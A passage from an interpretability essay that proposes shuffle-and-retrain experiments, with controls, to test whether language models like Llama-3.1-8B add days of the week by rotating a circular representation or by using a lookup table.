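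She therefore has to shuffle the circle and leave the other signs of the day in the activation vector unchanged. If the network still answers correctly, it does not need the circle for these sums. If it makes mistakes, it uses the circle, but perhaps only as a set of seven labels.

Retraining can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher removes the other signs of the day, leaving only the circle, and retrains the later layers on 35 of the 49 sums. She then tests the network on the other 14. She repeats this with the days in many different orders around the circle, including some of the 42 orders that allow addition by rotation.

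| Result for the 14 sums left out of retraining | Likely mechanism | What the days on the circle are |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong in every order | A table of separate answers | A nominal system |
| About equally good in every order | The network converts each day to a number and adds the numbers | A nominal system, although the numbers may be organized |
| Much better in orders that allow rotation | The network turns the circle | An organized family |

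Feucht and colleagues' findings suggest that Llama-3.1-8B would give the middle result. After a shuffle, it would have to relearn which position goes with which number, but it could then add the same way as before.

A network that rotates the circle might also give this result if its retrained layers learned to put the days back in order before adding. The researcher can look for a restored circle in those layers. She can also limit their retraining and compare the shuffled network with one whose circle she has rotated without changing the order of the days.

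None of these results would show that the days are a structural representation, because the sums never require the network to compare two days. The attention heads that detect the end of a line would provide a better test. A researcher could shuffle the character counts that one head receives, leave them unchanged for the rest of the model, and retrain only that head. If the head depends on the shape of the curve, retraining should restore its performance for very few of the possible shuffles, whereas a head with a separate direction for each count could recover from any of them.

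These experiments would produce activations that do not normally occur in the network. If the circle indicates Tuesday and the rest of the vector indicates Friday, the network's mistakes might come from that conflict rather than from the loss of order. As a control, the researcher could create equally large conflicts that leave the order intact, for example by moving every day forward by one position. Retraining the network makes the new activations familiar but also changes the network, so the results can show what the later layers can learn from an arrangement, but not necessarily what they did with the original one.

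Shuffle tests are also hard to interpret because, as Beckmann and Queloz stress, language models often use several mechanisms at once, including crude rules of thumb alongside more general methods. A network that normally adds by rotation could still answer correctly after a shuffle because it had also memorised the most common sums. Removing the other signs of the day, as Engels and colleagues did, prevents some of this compensation, but it may also force the network to rely on a circle that it doesn't usually use. Researchers should therefore shuffle the circle both with the other signs present and with them removed. If the shuffle causes mistakes only when the other signs are missing, the network may use the circle only as a backup.

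Small networks that learn only modular addition are good for checking the test. A researcher can save one copy of a network while it is still memorising its training sums, and another after it has begun to solve new ones. The test should classify the early copy as a lookup table and the later copy as a network that adds by rotating around a circle. If it classifies both the same way, its result on a language model would be little evidence of how that model computes.
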